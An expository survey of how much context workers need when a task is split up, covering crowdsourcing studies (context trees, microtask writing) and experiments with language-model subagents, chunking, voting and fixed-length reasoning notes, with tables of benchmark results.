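Salehi, Teevan and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks*, studied requesters who have a draft paragraph and want a stranger to improve it. They compared several ways of collecting context from the requester. Torres (2021), in *Examined Methods*, lists five:

- answers to general questions
- answers to specific questions
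- free comments and edits
- highlighting of strengths and weaknesses
- a statement of the main problem

Which of these helps depends on how good the draft is. Salehi and colleagues found that for an early draft, stating the biggest problem was valuable and took the requester little effort. For a later draft, highlighting the text that needed improving was more useful to the worker. Suppose an early draft about cycle helmets lists statistics but never says whether the law should require helmets. The requester can point this out in one sentence. Highlighting the weakest statistic would only lead the worker to improve a sentence that may be cut from the next draft.

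According to *Study 1*, a page of student notes on the website 1Cademy, the researchers tried all five methods on 66 mediocre paragraphs. This kind of communication helped most when the writing was poor or average, and a limited amount of it could make good paragraphs worse. According to 1Cademy's *Practical implications* (2021), requesters who could comment and edit freely often made small corrections and didn't mention the major problems. This supports the earlier doubt about giving the eye-surgery patient a longer brief to fill in. Asking requesters for the main problem takes less space than an open comment box, but it makes them think about what matters most.

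The formula W / (B − c) counts the worker's reading time but leaves out the requester's time. In 1Cademy's *Study 2* (2021), seven researchers gave feedback on paragraphs from the first study and rated how demanding each method was. The effort a method took didn't always match how much it helped. With the finished system, requesters took an average of 10.6 minutes to complete the task, according to 1Cademy's *Result*, so someone who could write the paragraph in ten minutes would save no time. The researchers who tried the system said the paragraphs matched what they would have written in content, but not in style. A requester can list the points a paragraph should make much more easily than the habits that make up a writing style.

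### What workers saw of the whole

Salehi's method needs a requester who already knows what the result should look like. When a job has many parts, each worker may also need to know what the others are doing. Turkomatic, which Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann presented in 2012, is close to factored cognition because its workers split the tasks themselves. According to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2021), workers could get confused if they didn't know how their piece fitted in, and might need to refer to earlier answers. Turkomatic therefore showed each worker an indented outline of all the subtasks, with the current one highlighted. Its developers left open how much context would be best.

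An outline works well for twenty subtasks but gets longer with every subtask that workers add. If each task splits into four and this happens five times, the full outline has 1,365 lines. A worker at the bottom could instead see only their own task and the chain of tasks above it, which would take six lines.

Other systems show workers less. *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks*, by Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh, describes MicroWriter, which divides writing a report into three kinds of small task. People contribute ideas, label them, and then write paragraphs from a few related ideas. They need to know little about what the others have done. The labels group ideas that belong in the same paragraph, much as the successful method for comparing calendars gave matching entries to the same worker. But people writing a report together usually know its purpose, so they need less explanation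 than strangers would.

Hahn, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Knowledge Accelerator* that large shared projects such as Wikipedia depend on a small number of people who keep track of the whole. They tried to do without such people by using software to organise many small contributions into an article answering a question, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016). The articles compared well with the top sources on the web, and their quality ratings approached or exceeded those of carefully edited, reputable ones.

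That comparison shows the articles were good enough to use. To find out how much dividing the work reduced their quality, you would also have to give one person the same sources and enough time to write the whole article. Drains are probably an easy subject to divide, because a paragraph about plungers doesn't depend much on the one about chemical cleaners.

Clues in a mystery depend on each other much more. *CrowdIA* describes a system that divides the documents in a case into "context slices" for individual workers, who pass their results through a fixed series of steps. Li and North studied 325 crowd workers who used such a process to investigate a fictional terrorist plot. Mistakes spread to later steps, and both the amount and the quality of the material affected how well people worked. Slicing has the same weakness as dividing up calendars. If one document gives a suspect's phone number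 and another shows who called it, a worker who sees only one of them has no reason to think it matters.

Sometimes a shared goal is enough to coordinate people. In one system for crowdsourcing short stories, workers first chose a high-level goal for the next revision, then broke it into small, concrete changes. In a field experiment, this produced better stories than ordinary repeated revision. A goal such as "make the reader doubt the narrator" adds only a few words to each brief.

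### Context trees: summaries up, then down

In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) tested more directly whether workers can judge a whole they haven't seen. Workers rated the importance of each passage in *Hard Feelings*, a 4,193-word detective story cut into 29 passages. In the story, two police officers may have left a man to die in a fire. One says the man's skin was cold and he was already dead, but the other says he felt warm. The man was dead, but he felt warm to the second officer, whose hands were cold from putting snow on someone else's burns. A worker who reads only the passage with the snow can't know that it solves the case.

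The process has an upward phase and a downward phase:

1. Workers read four neighbouring passages, about 580 words or 14% of the story, and write a summary. Four workers do this for each group of passages.
2. Other workers read the summaries of three neighbouring groups, vote for the best version of each, and write a summary of all three. This continues until there is a summary of the whole story.
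3. New workers start with that summary and read down through the more detailed ones to a single group. They describe the most important event in each part of the group and rate it from 1 to 7.
4. Software adjusts the ratings so that no part can be more important than the section it belongs to. If a subplot has a score of 0.5 and a worker rates its scenes 3, 3 and 6, the scenes get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

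The researchers did the same with a 104-minute film and compared context trees with ratings from workers who saw either four passages or everything. Experienced freelance reviewers, who also saw everything, provided the standard.

| Who rated the passages | What they saw | Cost for the story | Cost for the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, local view | Four neighbouring passages | $22 | $60 |
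| Crowd workers, context tree | A few passages or summaries, with the summaries above them | $70 | $210 |
| Crowd workers, full view | Everything | $40 | $80 |
| Freelance reviewers | Everything | $80 | $160 |

Verroios and Bernstein counted how many of each method's top scenes were also among the reviewers' top scenes. For the film, context trees got three to four times as many right as the local view on lists of fewer than nine scenes. For the story, they got about 50% more right on lists of up to eleven passages. On six-item lists, context trees did significantly worse than the full view for the story, while the difference for the film wasn't significant. In a sample rating they printed, three of the tree's top five passages from the story were also in the reviewers' top five, including the one with the snow.

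Another group of workers saw four passages and the summary of the whole, but none of the summaries in between. They did about as well as workers with the full tree on the story, but clearly worse on the film, because the summary of the whole left out important plot details. The overall plot was therefore enough context for the short story, but workers on the film also needed to know what was happening in their part of it.

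The tree cost more than showing everyone everything, and for the film it cost more than hiring the reviewers. Verroios and Bernstein estimate how much work it takes. Compared with the same number of people each reading the whole text once, the ratio for a long text is about

2 + 3 / (b − 1)

where b is the number of parts that each worker combines. With b = 4, the tree takes three times as much work, however long the text is. A context tree therefore doesn't save labour. Its advantage is that many people can work at once on a text that is too long for any of them to read.

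Each worker's brief gets longer with the text, but slowly. If every worker combines four parts, a text a thousand times as long needs about five more levels. With 100-word summaries, a worker at the bottom then has another 500 words to read, which takes about two minutes. The extra reading therefore grows with the logarithm of the text's length, provided that a 100-word summary still contains what the workers below need. That becomes less likely as the text gets longer, because someone summarising four passages can't know which small detail will matter many chapters later. Verroios and Bernstein limit the method to material that workers can summarise in a form quicker to read than the original. They tested it on two works that one person could finish in under two hours, so they didn't measure how quality changes with length.

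A crowd also solved a puzzle of 462,400 words in a grid. Related words formed numbers and letters, and sequences of those formed a picture of a tennis player. After the upward phase, most of the racket and torso was missing. Workers then rated the lower-level pieces by how much they mattered to the picture, and the missing parts became much clearer. Using the overall picture helped correct mistakes made by people who had seen only a small part of the grid.

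### When a theory narrows the next person's search

An experiment by Derex and his colleagues, which Scientific American covered in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, compared passing on results with and without an explanation. Students in Lille worked in chains of five and tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a movable weight, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Each student had five tries, and the next student saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

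In 14 of the chains, students passed on nothing else. The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth; the maximum possible was about 154. But the fifth students understood the wheels no better than the first. On a ten-question test of which of two wheels would be faster, the first students averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth 4.47, where guessing would give about 3.3.

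In another 14 chains, students also passed on a theory of up to 340 characters about what makes the wheel faster. Their wheels improved at about the same rate, and their understanding also barely changed, but the theories strongly affected which wheels they tried.

The wheel's speed depends on two factors. Keeping the weights close to the axle makes the wheel easier to spin, but moving the top and right weights outwards can give it a better start, so the best wheel is a compromise between the two. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Fifteen learned only about keeping the weights close, 17 learned only about shifting the balance, and 18 got irrelevant theories.

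Students who learned only about keeping the weights close mostly tried balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see what an unbalanced wheel could do. They did better than students without a theory on test questions about that factor, but worse on questions about balance. Students who inherited the other partial theory showed the opposite pattern. The narrow search probably caused the gap, because students without a theory who happened to try only balanced wheels had the same one.

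With two factors, the gain on one roughly cancelled the loss on the other, so theories didn't slow the chains down on average. Derex and his colleagues expect partial theories to do more harm when many factors matter, but they didn't test this. Their comparison of different theories was exploratory, and some of the groups were small.

A brief can also limit workers to one approach. If a Relay player writes "the solution must use prime factors", later players may spend their turns on prime factors and never test another idea. Writing "prime factors worked for numbers up to 1,000, and nobody has tried anything else" takes little more space and leaves later players free to try other approaches.

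The experiment doesn't show that people can improve things without understanding them at all. Morin, a critic quoted in Scientific American, points out that the students didn't try arrangements at random and avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. They also learned the wheel's speed after every attempt, so they could tell which wheels were worth copying. Someone judging an argument about a film review gets no score after each guess, so a chain of such judges would have no reliable way to decide which judgments to keep.

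### Plans made before the work begins

Crowdsourcing studies usually test a plan that researchers designed in advance. Verroios and Bernstein designed context trees knowing that people can summarise a story from the bottom up. They decided how many passages each worker would read, and asked for a standard name for each character so that the summaries would fit together. The workers didn't have to think of any of this. In factored cognition, a decomposer may get any question and has to work out how to split it, often with the same small budget as everyone else. The success of a context tree is therefore good evidence that people can manage with short briefs once someone has designed the procedure, but much weaker evidence that people with short briefs could have designed it.

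Crowd workers also often know what the whole job is for, since researchers who want a good article at a low price have no reason to hide a goal that fits in a sentence. Ought restricted context on purpose, so crowdsourcing results may make working from short briefs look easier than it would be in factored cognition.

Fixed plans handle unexpected findings poorly. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine studied this problem in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017). According to 1Cademy's *Implications for Future Design* (2021), they concluded that workflows are a poor fit for complex work with changing goals, although some structure is still important. Suppose a team is building an app for reporting potholes, and a tester finds that most users want to report broken street lights. Every brief written for the original plan may now be wrong, and someone who knows the whole project has to decide which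 to rewrite.

*Flash Organizations*, by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, similarly argues that small-task workflows work only when someone can plan the whole path in advance. It proposes giving crowd workers roles in hierarchical teams so that they can adapt as the work goes on. Valentine and Bernstein's October 2025 book, *Flash Teams*, also describes teams that change direction when circumstances change. But to adapt well, team members have to know more about the project than a worker with one isolated task, so this flexibility probably requires longer briefs.

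One way factored cognition is more flexible than a fixed workflow is that a decomposer can read one answer before deciding what to ask next. This helps only if workers report what they find. A tester whose brief is "Check whether the submit button works" can correctly answer yes and never mention the street lights. Adding "Tell me about anything users tried to do and couldn't" would reveal the problem, even if whoever wrote the brief didn't anticipate it.

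Researchers have also begun to adapt crowdsourcing methods for language models. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to compare ways of arranging such work, including giving the same task to several workers or letting them communicate. Some trade-offs will differ for models. A person needs about 17 minutes to read the story *Hard Feelings*, but a language model with a large enough context window can process it all at once.

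## Experiments with language models that receive only a subtask

A fresh run of a language model remembers nothing from earlier runs, so an experimenter can test the same model on *Hard Feelings* whole and in pieces. One run gets the full problem, another gets only a brief, and the experimenter compares the answers. People remember what they have read, so an experiment with people needs different readers for the two versions, and differences in their ability can affect the comparison. People also pick up context by accident, as Ought's film judges did when they saw several steps of the same argument.

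The experimenter also knows exactly what each brief contained. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* writes the brief as Π(x), where x is everything written so far and Π is a rule that selects what the model sees next. The rule must satisfy Π(Π(x)) = Π(x), so applying it again to a finished brief leaves the brief unchanged.

These tests also have weaknesses. A model may have been trained on a famous novel, so its answers may still draw on the book even when the brief leaves it out. Dividing the work also tends to change how much text the model writes in total, and writing more can improve an answer even when the work isn't divided.

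A model can read an extra page of context in very little time, but the page takes up part of the context window and costs money. Models also often answer less accurately when they have more to read, so a long brief can do harm even when it fits easily in the window.

### Answering each subquestion in a fresh context

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of getting a model to reason before it answers a multiple-choice question, such as whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon dog, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

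- With *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step in one continuous text.
- With *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it writes subquestions and answers them, still in one text with the original question in view.
- With *factored decomposition*, it writes subquestions, and a fresh run answers each one without seeing the original question or the other subquestions.

In the last method, a worker might receive only "How big is an average Great Dane?", along with standard instructions and examples. The decomposer can refer to an earlier answer in a subquestion, and it replaces the reference with that answer before the worker sees the subquestion. A final run then gets the original question and the answers to all the subquestions.

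On 1,200 questions from four collections, the model answered 86.0% correctly with chain of thought, 85.6% with chain-of-thought decomposition and 81.8% with factored decomposition. The last two methods both use subquestions, but only factored decomposition answers them in isolation. The 3.8-point gap between them, or about 46 questions, is a rough estimate of how much isolation reduces accuracy, because the methods also differ in when the model writes its subquestions. Factored decomposition still did better than the 79.7% the model scored when it saw examples but answered without written reasoning.

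Some of the loss came from poor briefs. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without more context, then asked it again without fixing it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose their examples partly to prevent this, but they don't report how often it still happened.

The researchers isolated the workers mainly to make the written reasoning more *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. When they inserted a mistake into the reasoning, the final answer changed for 9.6% of questions with chain of thought and 33.6% with factored decomposition. The model therefore relied more on its written reasoning with factored decomposition, as an overseer who checks individual steps needs it to.

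In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 64.7% with chain of thought and 56.5% with chain-of-thought decomposition, but only to 72.6% with factored decomposition. Workers who see only "How big is an average Great Dane?" can't be swayed by the user's opinion about Scooby-Doo. The best method in the ordinary test was no longer the best when the context was misleading.

Each of these briefs could be a single sentence because the model had learned the necessary background in training. A model can answer a question about the size of a Great Dane without added context, but to answer one about clause 4 of an unpublished contract, it needs at least the text of the clause.

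### Telling the decomposer to include everything

A decomposer that sees the whole problem may leave out information that its workers need. To prevent this, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, told the model that its workers wouldn't see the original problem or each other's subtasks, so each description must "include all necessary data and instructions". A worker can split its subtask again, but it never receives the history of the tasks above it, because that history would get longer with every level.

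The model could split a problem by giving each worker the same instruction with a different part of the data, such as a quarter of a list, or by giving the workers different operations to perform on the same data. Splitting the data makes the briefs shorter at every level, but splitting the operations copies the full data into each brief. If four workers each look for a different kind of error in a 200-page report, each must still read all 200 pages.

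The researchers tested this with Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, on 100 problems at each of several sizes. They ran the undivided method repeatedly and took its most consistent answer, so that both methods used similar amounts of computing. In one task, the model had to pick out a certain letter from each word in a list. With examples of that task in the instructions, dividing the list began to help between 20 and 50 words. In another task, the model had to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list, and dividing began to help between five and seven words. On shorter lists, the undivided method did as well or better.

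Sometimes the model referred to another worker's answer in the wrong format, so the software didn't insert that answer. The next worker then got the brief "Reverse the following list:" with no list. The run that combined the answers could see the parent problem, so it could notice the mistake, and in these cases it tried to solve the whole problem itself. This can work only if the problem is small enough for one run, and dividing such small problems matters least.

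Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also give a formula for when splitting should pay. Leaving out such rescues, the chance of a correct final answer is

P(split is right) × P(merge is right) × P(every part is right)

Dividing a problem can help only if splitting and merging together succeed more often than solving the problem directly. Suppose a model solves a problem directly 90% of the time, and is right 95% of the time at splitting and 95% at merging. Even with perfect workers, the divided method is right only 90.25% of the time. With four parts, each worker would have to be right 99.93% of the time to match the direct method. On a harder problem that the model solves directly only 40% of the time, four workers who are each right 90% of the time would raise the success rate to 59%, given the same splitting and merging rates.

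### Cutting a long document into chunks

The simplest way to limit what a worker reads is to cut a document into equal chunks. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, gave each chunk to a separate worker and had a manager combine the answers. They separate three losses by multiplying three fractions:

share of the ideal score kept = task × aggregation × worker

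The *task* fraction is the share of the ideal score that the best possible manager could get if every worker returned a perfect answer in the required format. It falls when the solution depends on links between chunks. The *aggregation* fraction is the share of that best manager's score that the actual manager gets from the same perfect answers. The *worker* fraction is the share of the actual manager's score that remains when the workers' actual answers replace the perfect ones. The three fractions multiply, so a system with fractions of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8 keeps about 68% of the ideal score.

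A poor brief can lose information even on an easy task. Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number in a list, with 3, 5 and 90 in one chunk and 40 and 60 in the next. If the brief tells each worker to return the second smallest number in its chunk, the manager receives only 5 and 60, which isn't enough to find the answer. Each worker should instead return its two smallest numbers, so that the manager receives 3, 5, 40 and 60. In these experiments, another model wrote the instructions for the workers and manager and learned to make this kind of change. Its instructions worked better than simple manual ones on the two tasks where the researchers examined this.

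The results for Llama 3.1 70B on texts of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, show how much the best chunk size depends on the task:

| Task | Whole text | 1,000-token chunks | 16,000-token chunks | 64,000-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Find, say, the second smallest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Answer open questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
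| Summarize a book | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Name a speaker hidden in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

In the first two tasks, reading everything at once lowers the model's accuracy so much that almost any division helps. Llama with 16,000-token chunks beat the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 on the number task when it read the whole list. Open questions and summaries need chunks of moderate size. Naming the speaker depends on conversations throughout the script, and Llama's workers did about as well as a single reader only when each saw half of it, which is close to the case where each subtask needs nearly the whole problem.

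But the evidence from the speaker task is weaker than the Llama results suggest. All the scores are low, and GPT-4o mini's hardly changed with chunk size. It scored between 0.12 and 0.18 on chunks and 0.19 on the whole text. Xu and colleagues also couldn't measure the three losses directly, so they inferred them from how scores changed.

Letting neighbouring chunks share 1,000 tokens didn't help Llama name the speaker, and with 16,000-token chunks it lowered the score for open questions from 0.63 to 0.54. An overlap preserves a link between the end of one chunk and the start of the next, but not between chapters as far apart as 2 and 30.

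Xu and colleagues argue that splitting a text into chunks must eventually work better than reading it all at once if the loss from a single reading grows faster than the text while the loss per chunk stays bounded. But the better method can still score poorly. If each chunk reduces the remaining score by 1%, the system keeps 37% after 100 chunks and almost nothing after 1,000. The assumption that the loss per chunk stays bounded also fails if longer texts have more links between chunks. The study used models from 2024. Newer models that read long texts better would need to split them less often, but any links cut by splitting would still be lost.

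When chunks help, finding a good chunk size takes little computation. For open questions and summaries, the researchers tried each size on only ten documents, then used the best one on the full set. This gave the same score as a full search for five of the six combinations of model and task.

### Bridge edges and the cost of a brief

Equal chunks take no account of which parts depend on each other. Yuan and colleagues start with the dependencies and ask where someone could cut an AI agent's run, which is its record of what it did and saw at each step. They draw an arrow from an earlier step i to a later step t if erasing step i from the record would make the agent's action at t noticeably worse. If Q is the expected value of that action and δ is a small threshold, the condition is

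Q(action at t, without step i) < Q(action at t, with the full record) − δ

The steps and arrows form a *dependency graph*. A *bridge edge* is an arrow whose removal would split the graph into two unconnected parts. Suppose an agent takes three steps to find the cheapest date for a trip and three more to book a hotel for that date. If only the date matters to the booking, the arrow from step 3 to step 4 is a bridge edge, and a second worker can book the hotel from a brief containing the date. Cutting every bridge edge divides the graph into pieces, and the cut edges connect those pieces in a tree.

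To work out the saving, Yuan and colleagues count how much earlier material the agent has in its context at each step. For one piece of the run, the cost has two parts:

1. For every step, add the cost of all earlier steps in the same piece.
2. For every bridge edge coming in, take the cost of the step it comes from and multiply it by the number of steps that have to carry it, from the step that first needs it to the end of the piece.

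If the six steps of the trip each cost 1 to keep in context, the totals are:

| Arrangement | Context within the pieces | Context brought in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six steps in one context | 0+1+2+3+4+5 = 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Two pieces of three, one result needed from step 4 on | (0+1+2) + (0+1+2) = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 9 |
| Two pieces of three, all three results needed from step 4 on | (0+1+2) + (0+1+2) = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 15 |

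In the last row, the saving disappears. This might happen if the second worker has to explain how the first one chose the date, and so needs every step of the search. Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting a run at a single bridge edge never increases the total, but their lemma does not apply to the last row. If the first three steps build on each other and all feed into step 4, removing any single arrow still leaves the halves connected, so there is no bridge edge to cut.

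The lemma holds because, in a single context, every step in the second half carries everything from the first half. After the cut, the second half carries only one of those earlier steps, starting at the point where it needs that step.

The same count applies between these extremes. A run of 100 steps totals 4,950 in one context. Split into two halves, it totals 2,450 plus 50 for each earlier result that the second worker carries from the start. The total therefore rises linearly with the length of the brief, from 2,500 with one result to 2,950 with ten and 4,950 again with all fifty.

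The formula leaves out the work of writing instructions, planning the split and combining the answers. It also leaves out summaries, which could shorten the single agent's record. It assumes that every step contributes to a later one, since people can drop useless steps.

### Delegation on four benchmarks

The graph is complete only when the run is over, so a decomposer has to predict the bridge edges. Yuan and colleagues built SAIGE to do this. At each step, SAIGE estimates which later steps will need the result. If only one will, and the link looks like a bridge edge, SAIGE starts a subagent for the work that follows. Agents store their results and look up each other's when they need them.

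The researchers compared SAIGE with a single agent and three existing methods for dividing work. All of them used the same underlying software. The methods that divided the work could use at most four agents, and those agents could not start subagents. The benchmarks covered difficult command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.1), writing a software library from a description (NL2Repo), research reports (Deep Research Bench II) and everyday assistant tasks (AgentIF-OneDay).

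| Benchmark | Model | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.71 | 67.47–71.49 | 75.50 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.11 | 69.07–73.09 | 75.10 |
| NL2Repo | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.74 | 41.04–47.37 | 49.23 |
| NL2Repo | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.06 | 45.38–52.27 | 53.25 |
| Deep Research Bench II | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.49 | 48.40–54.43 | 55.23 |
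| Deep Research Bench II | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.75 | 50.92–54.18 | 55.67 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.57 | 52.67–65.85 | 71.80 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.25 | 62.83–67.18 | 74.36 |

On the two programming benchmarks, the existing methods always did worse than the single agent, and SAIGE roughly matched it. On everyday tasks, SAIGE beat the single agent by 18 points with DeepSeek and 12 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The paper's table has no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The Terminal Bench percentages are consistent with 249 attempts, in which case the single DeepSeek agent succeeded in only three more than SAIGE.

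Yuan and colleagues attribute the pattern to dependencies between steps. In one Terminal Bench run they analysed, many steps relied on much earlier ones, because each command used files and settings that previous commands had produced. In a run from AgentIF-OneDay, most steps depended only on the step or two before. This fits the scores, but two runs are a small sample.

In one Terminal Bench task, a small omission from a brief was enough to stall the work. The task is to build the game Doom for one type of processor so that it runs in a supplied emulator, a program that imitates that processor. One agent found out how the emulator arranges its memory, but the brief for the agent doing the build left this out. The build agent kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem, another agent kept rebuilding and testing the game, and neither made progress. A larger budget wouldn't have helped,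 because the missing information was short and the decomposer hadn't identified it as something the build needed.

SAIGE's cuts matched the researchers' own reading of the AgentIF-OneDay runs only moderately well. With DeepSeek, it scored 0.66 on a combined measure of missed and mistaken cuts, where 1 is perfect. Mistaken cuts seemed to do more harm, because they can leave an agent waiting for information it never receives, while a missed cut leaves one agent with more to read than necessary.

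The researchers also varied the number of agents and the levels of nesting with DeepSeek. On AgentIF-OneDay, the score rose from 62.46 with two agents to 71.80 with four, then fell to 64.02 with six. These tasks had an average of 2.82 bridge edges, which would divide them into about four pieces. Allowing subagents to start subagents lowered the score to 66.39, and a third level lowered it to 63.17. Yang and his co-authors proved that unlimited nesting lets a model carry out longer computations, but tasks with only four natural pieces don't need it.

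When agents couldn't look up information as they needed it, the AgentIF-OneDay score fell to 66.22 and the amount of text they read rose by 28%. On the research reports, reading rose by 47%. Sending everything at the start was therefore less effective than letting workers use pointers to fetch information later, and it made them read more.

Even so, SAIGE saved much less reading than the six-step example might suggest. On the two benchmarks where it clearly did better, it read only 2% less than the single agent when using DeepSeek, and 4 to 5% less when using GPT-5.6 Luna. On Terminal Bench, it read 5% and 13% more. Its advantage was mostly better answers. Single agents on the everyday and research tasks tended to lose track of a long process and stop too early, which shorter contexts may prevent. But SAIGE also wrote almost three times as much text as the single agent on the research reports,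 which may explain part of the gain.

It's also unclear how short the briefs were, because the paper reports only total tokens. In its published algorithm, a new subagent receives the parent's history as well as instructions, although according to the text, agents look up only what they need. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which tasks to divide than about the smallest brief that would work.

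*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes between kinds of task. On fixed sets of problems, adding agents can steadily improve results. For example, five agents reached 89% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Coordination overhead and the spread of errors matter more on tasks where agents must keep acting and responding to what happens. A single agent can consult its full history at every step, while a group has to decide what to pass on. Steps that can run in parallel require few such decisions, but when steps must run in sequence, each handover can lose something that a later step needs.

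### A million steps with a brief of constant size

Long sequences aren't always hard to divide. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but almost never with many more.

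Meyerson and colleagues gave each move in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle to a separate worker. Each worker received the strategy and the current positions of the disks, and returned one move and the new positions. Twenty disks have about 3.5 billion possible arrangements, so their positions can be encoded in 32 bits, and the brief doesn't get longer even after a million moves. As in Savitch's recursion, the state is complete, so the worker doesn't need to see earlier moves.

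Each worker still makes mistakes. If a model is right 99% of the time, its chance of getting through even 100 moves without an error is 37%. So several workers answered each brief, and the system accepted a move only when it was k votes ahead of every other. If a worker is right with probability p and there is one rival answer, the correct move wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so the whole solution has about a one-in-three chance of being perfect. With k = 4, that chance rises to about 99%. The system also discarded badly formatted answers, since a worker that gets the format wrong may have made other mistakes. With these methods, fairly small models completed the puzzle without an error.

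Voting works only if the correct answer is the most likely one, and a brief that omits something important can make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose each of Ought's judges who saw only the "rich kids" quotation had a 40% chance of rejecting the false claim. Requiring a lead of four votes would then reduce the chance of a correct verdict to 16%. Extra workers given the same brief would mostly repeat the mistake.

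The researchers divided the task into steps themselves, and they call finding good decompositions a separate open question. They chose the puzzle to test reliable execution and acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve it. The result is strong evidence that a task can be very long without needing longer briefs, but it doesn't show how workers would discover a strategy they don't already have.

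### Notes that stay the same length

In the Relay experiment, people did have to find the strategy, and their notes grew to ten pages. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a language model to work in a relay whose notes can't grow. Models that reason before answering normally keep all their earlier reasoning in context. Here, the model had a limit of 8,000 tokens. When it reached the limit, the system cleared the context and started again with the problem and the last 4,000 tokens of reasoning. (It also kept the first hundred tokens, which might contain a plan.)

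The system cuts the reasoning by length, so anything more than 4,000 tokens back disappears unless the model has written it down again. Nobody tells the model what to keep, but training rewards correct final answers, so the model learns to write down what it will need in the next turn.

The notes take up half of each turn after the first, however long the reasoning runs. Writing 24,000 tokens of reasoning takes five turns, and writing 96,000 takes 23. The number of turns grows only in proportion to the work because the brief, c in the formula W / (B − c), stays at 4,000 tokens.

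On competition mathematics, a small model trained this way matched or outperformed the same model trained to keep 24,000 tokens in one context. It also kept improving when it reasoned for longer than it had in training, while the ordinary version levelled off. The researchers estimate that training for reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens would take one high-end processor seven months, compared with 27 months for the usual method.

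Several models could work this way without special training and kept most of their usual accuracy. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B also did so on programming, crosswords and doctoral-level science questions. Perhaps models restate their progress often enough that the last few pages usually contain what they need.

The comparison with Relay suggests that fixed-length notes can work when the next worker has the same knowledge and habits as the last and both have had a lot of practice. Relay's players had neither advantage. The model also had easier material to pass on, since a competition problem takes only a few lines to state and the solver can usually write the important intermediate results in a few more. Training can't remove the limit for comparing two calendars, though, because a model that can't reread them will lose any free slots that don't fit into 4,000 tokens.

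### Keeping the problem outside the context

A model can avoid that loss if the full text stays available. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) introduces a system that stores the input as a variable in a programming session and never puts the whole input in the main model's context. The model writes code to search the input, extract parts, and send them to other runs of a language model. This system differs from the recursive model that Yang and his co-authors studied, in which every run saw the entire input.

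Because the variable's name points to the document, the first brief can contain just a question and that name, however long the document is. The model decides how to split the document after looking at parts of it, instead of following a plan that researchers wrote in advance. It still misses anything that neither its code nor its workers examine.

The developers report that the method works well for long inputs and for general reasoning, with several models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports second-hand that GPT-5-mini with recursion outperformed the larger GPT-5 without it on difficult tests with long inputs, and cost less per question. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that a weaker model reading in pieces can beat a stronger one reading everything at once.

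Searching with a program also helps when a worker has no reason to open a pointer, as with the schedule at the back of one of the two contracts. A program can find every occurrence of "notice" in eighty pages without a worker reading them. It would find the schedule if the word appears there, but would miss it if the schedule says only that large orders "require ninety days".

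## Reports from companies and from makers of multi-agent AI products

Companies routinely divide up intellectual work, and since 2025 several have sold AI products that divide it automatically. Their reports cover messier jobs than researchers can easily score, but most of the reports have no comparison group, and the AI companies are writing about products they sell. An engineer's story about a brief that went wrong is good evidence that such failures happen, but we usually can't tell from it how common they are or how much a better brief would have helped.

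### The lawyer and the business owner

In his 2022 post retelling the Relay story, John Wentworth argued that the result was predictable, because anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly humans split up problems. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. Wentworth thinks most real bureaucrats are trying to help and that their organisations fail because good coordination is scarce, so he does not think HCH can be defended on the grounds that everyone in it is trying to help.

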